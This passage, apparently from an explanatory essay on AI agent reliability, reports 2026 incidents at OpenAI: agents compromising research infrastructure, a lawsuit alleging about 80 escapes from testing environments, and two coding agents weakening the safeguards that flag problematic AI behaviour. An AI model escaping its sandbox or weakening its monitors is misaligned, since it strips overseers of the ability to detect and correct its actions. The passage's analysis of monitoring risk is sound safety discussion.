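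The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened inside OpenAI. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train them, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments.

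These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks the agents attempted. Eighty incidents would be alarming in a few thousand runs but rare in a hundred million, though perhaps still too many if one of them did enough damage. The agents were also experimental systems inside an AI laboratory, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a Dot will order the wrong thing.

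Incident reports give some idea of how bad a failure can be. In a report of 20 October, OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A firm that relies on an automatic monitor in place of a person has to make sure that the agent can't edit the monitor. Otherwise the most serious failure may also disable the monitor that should detect it.
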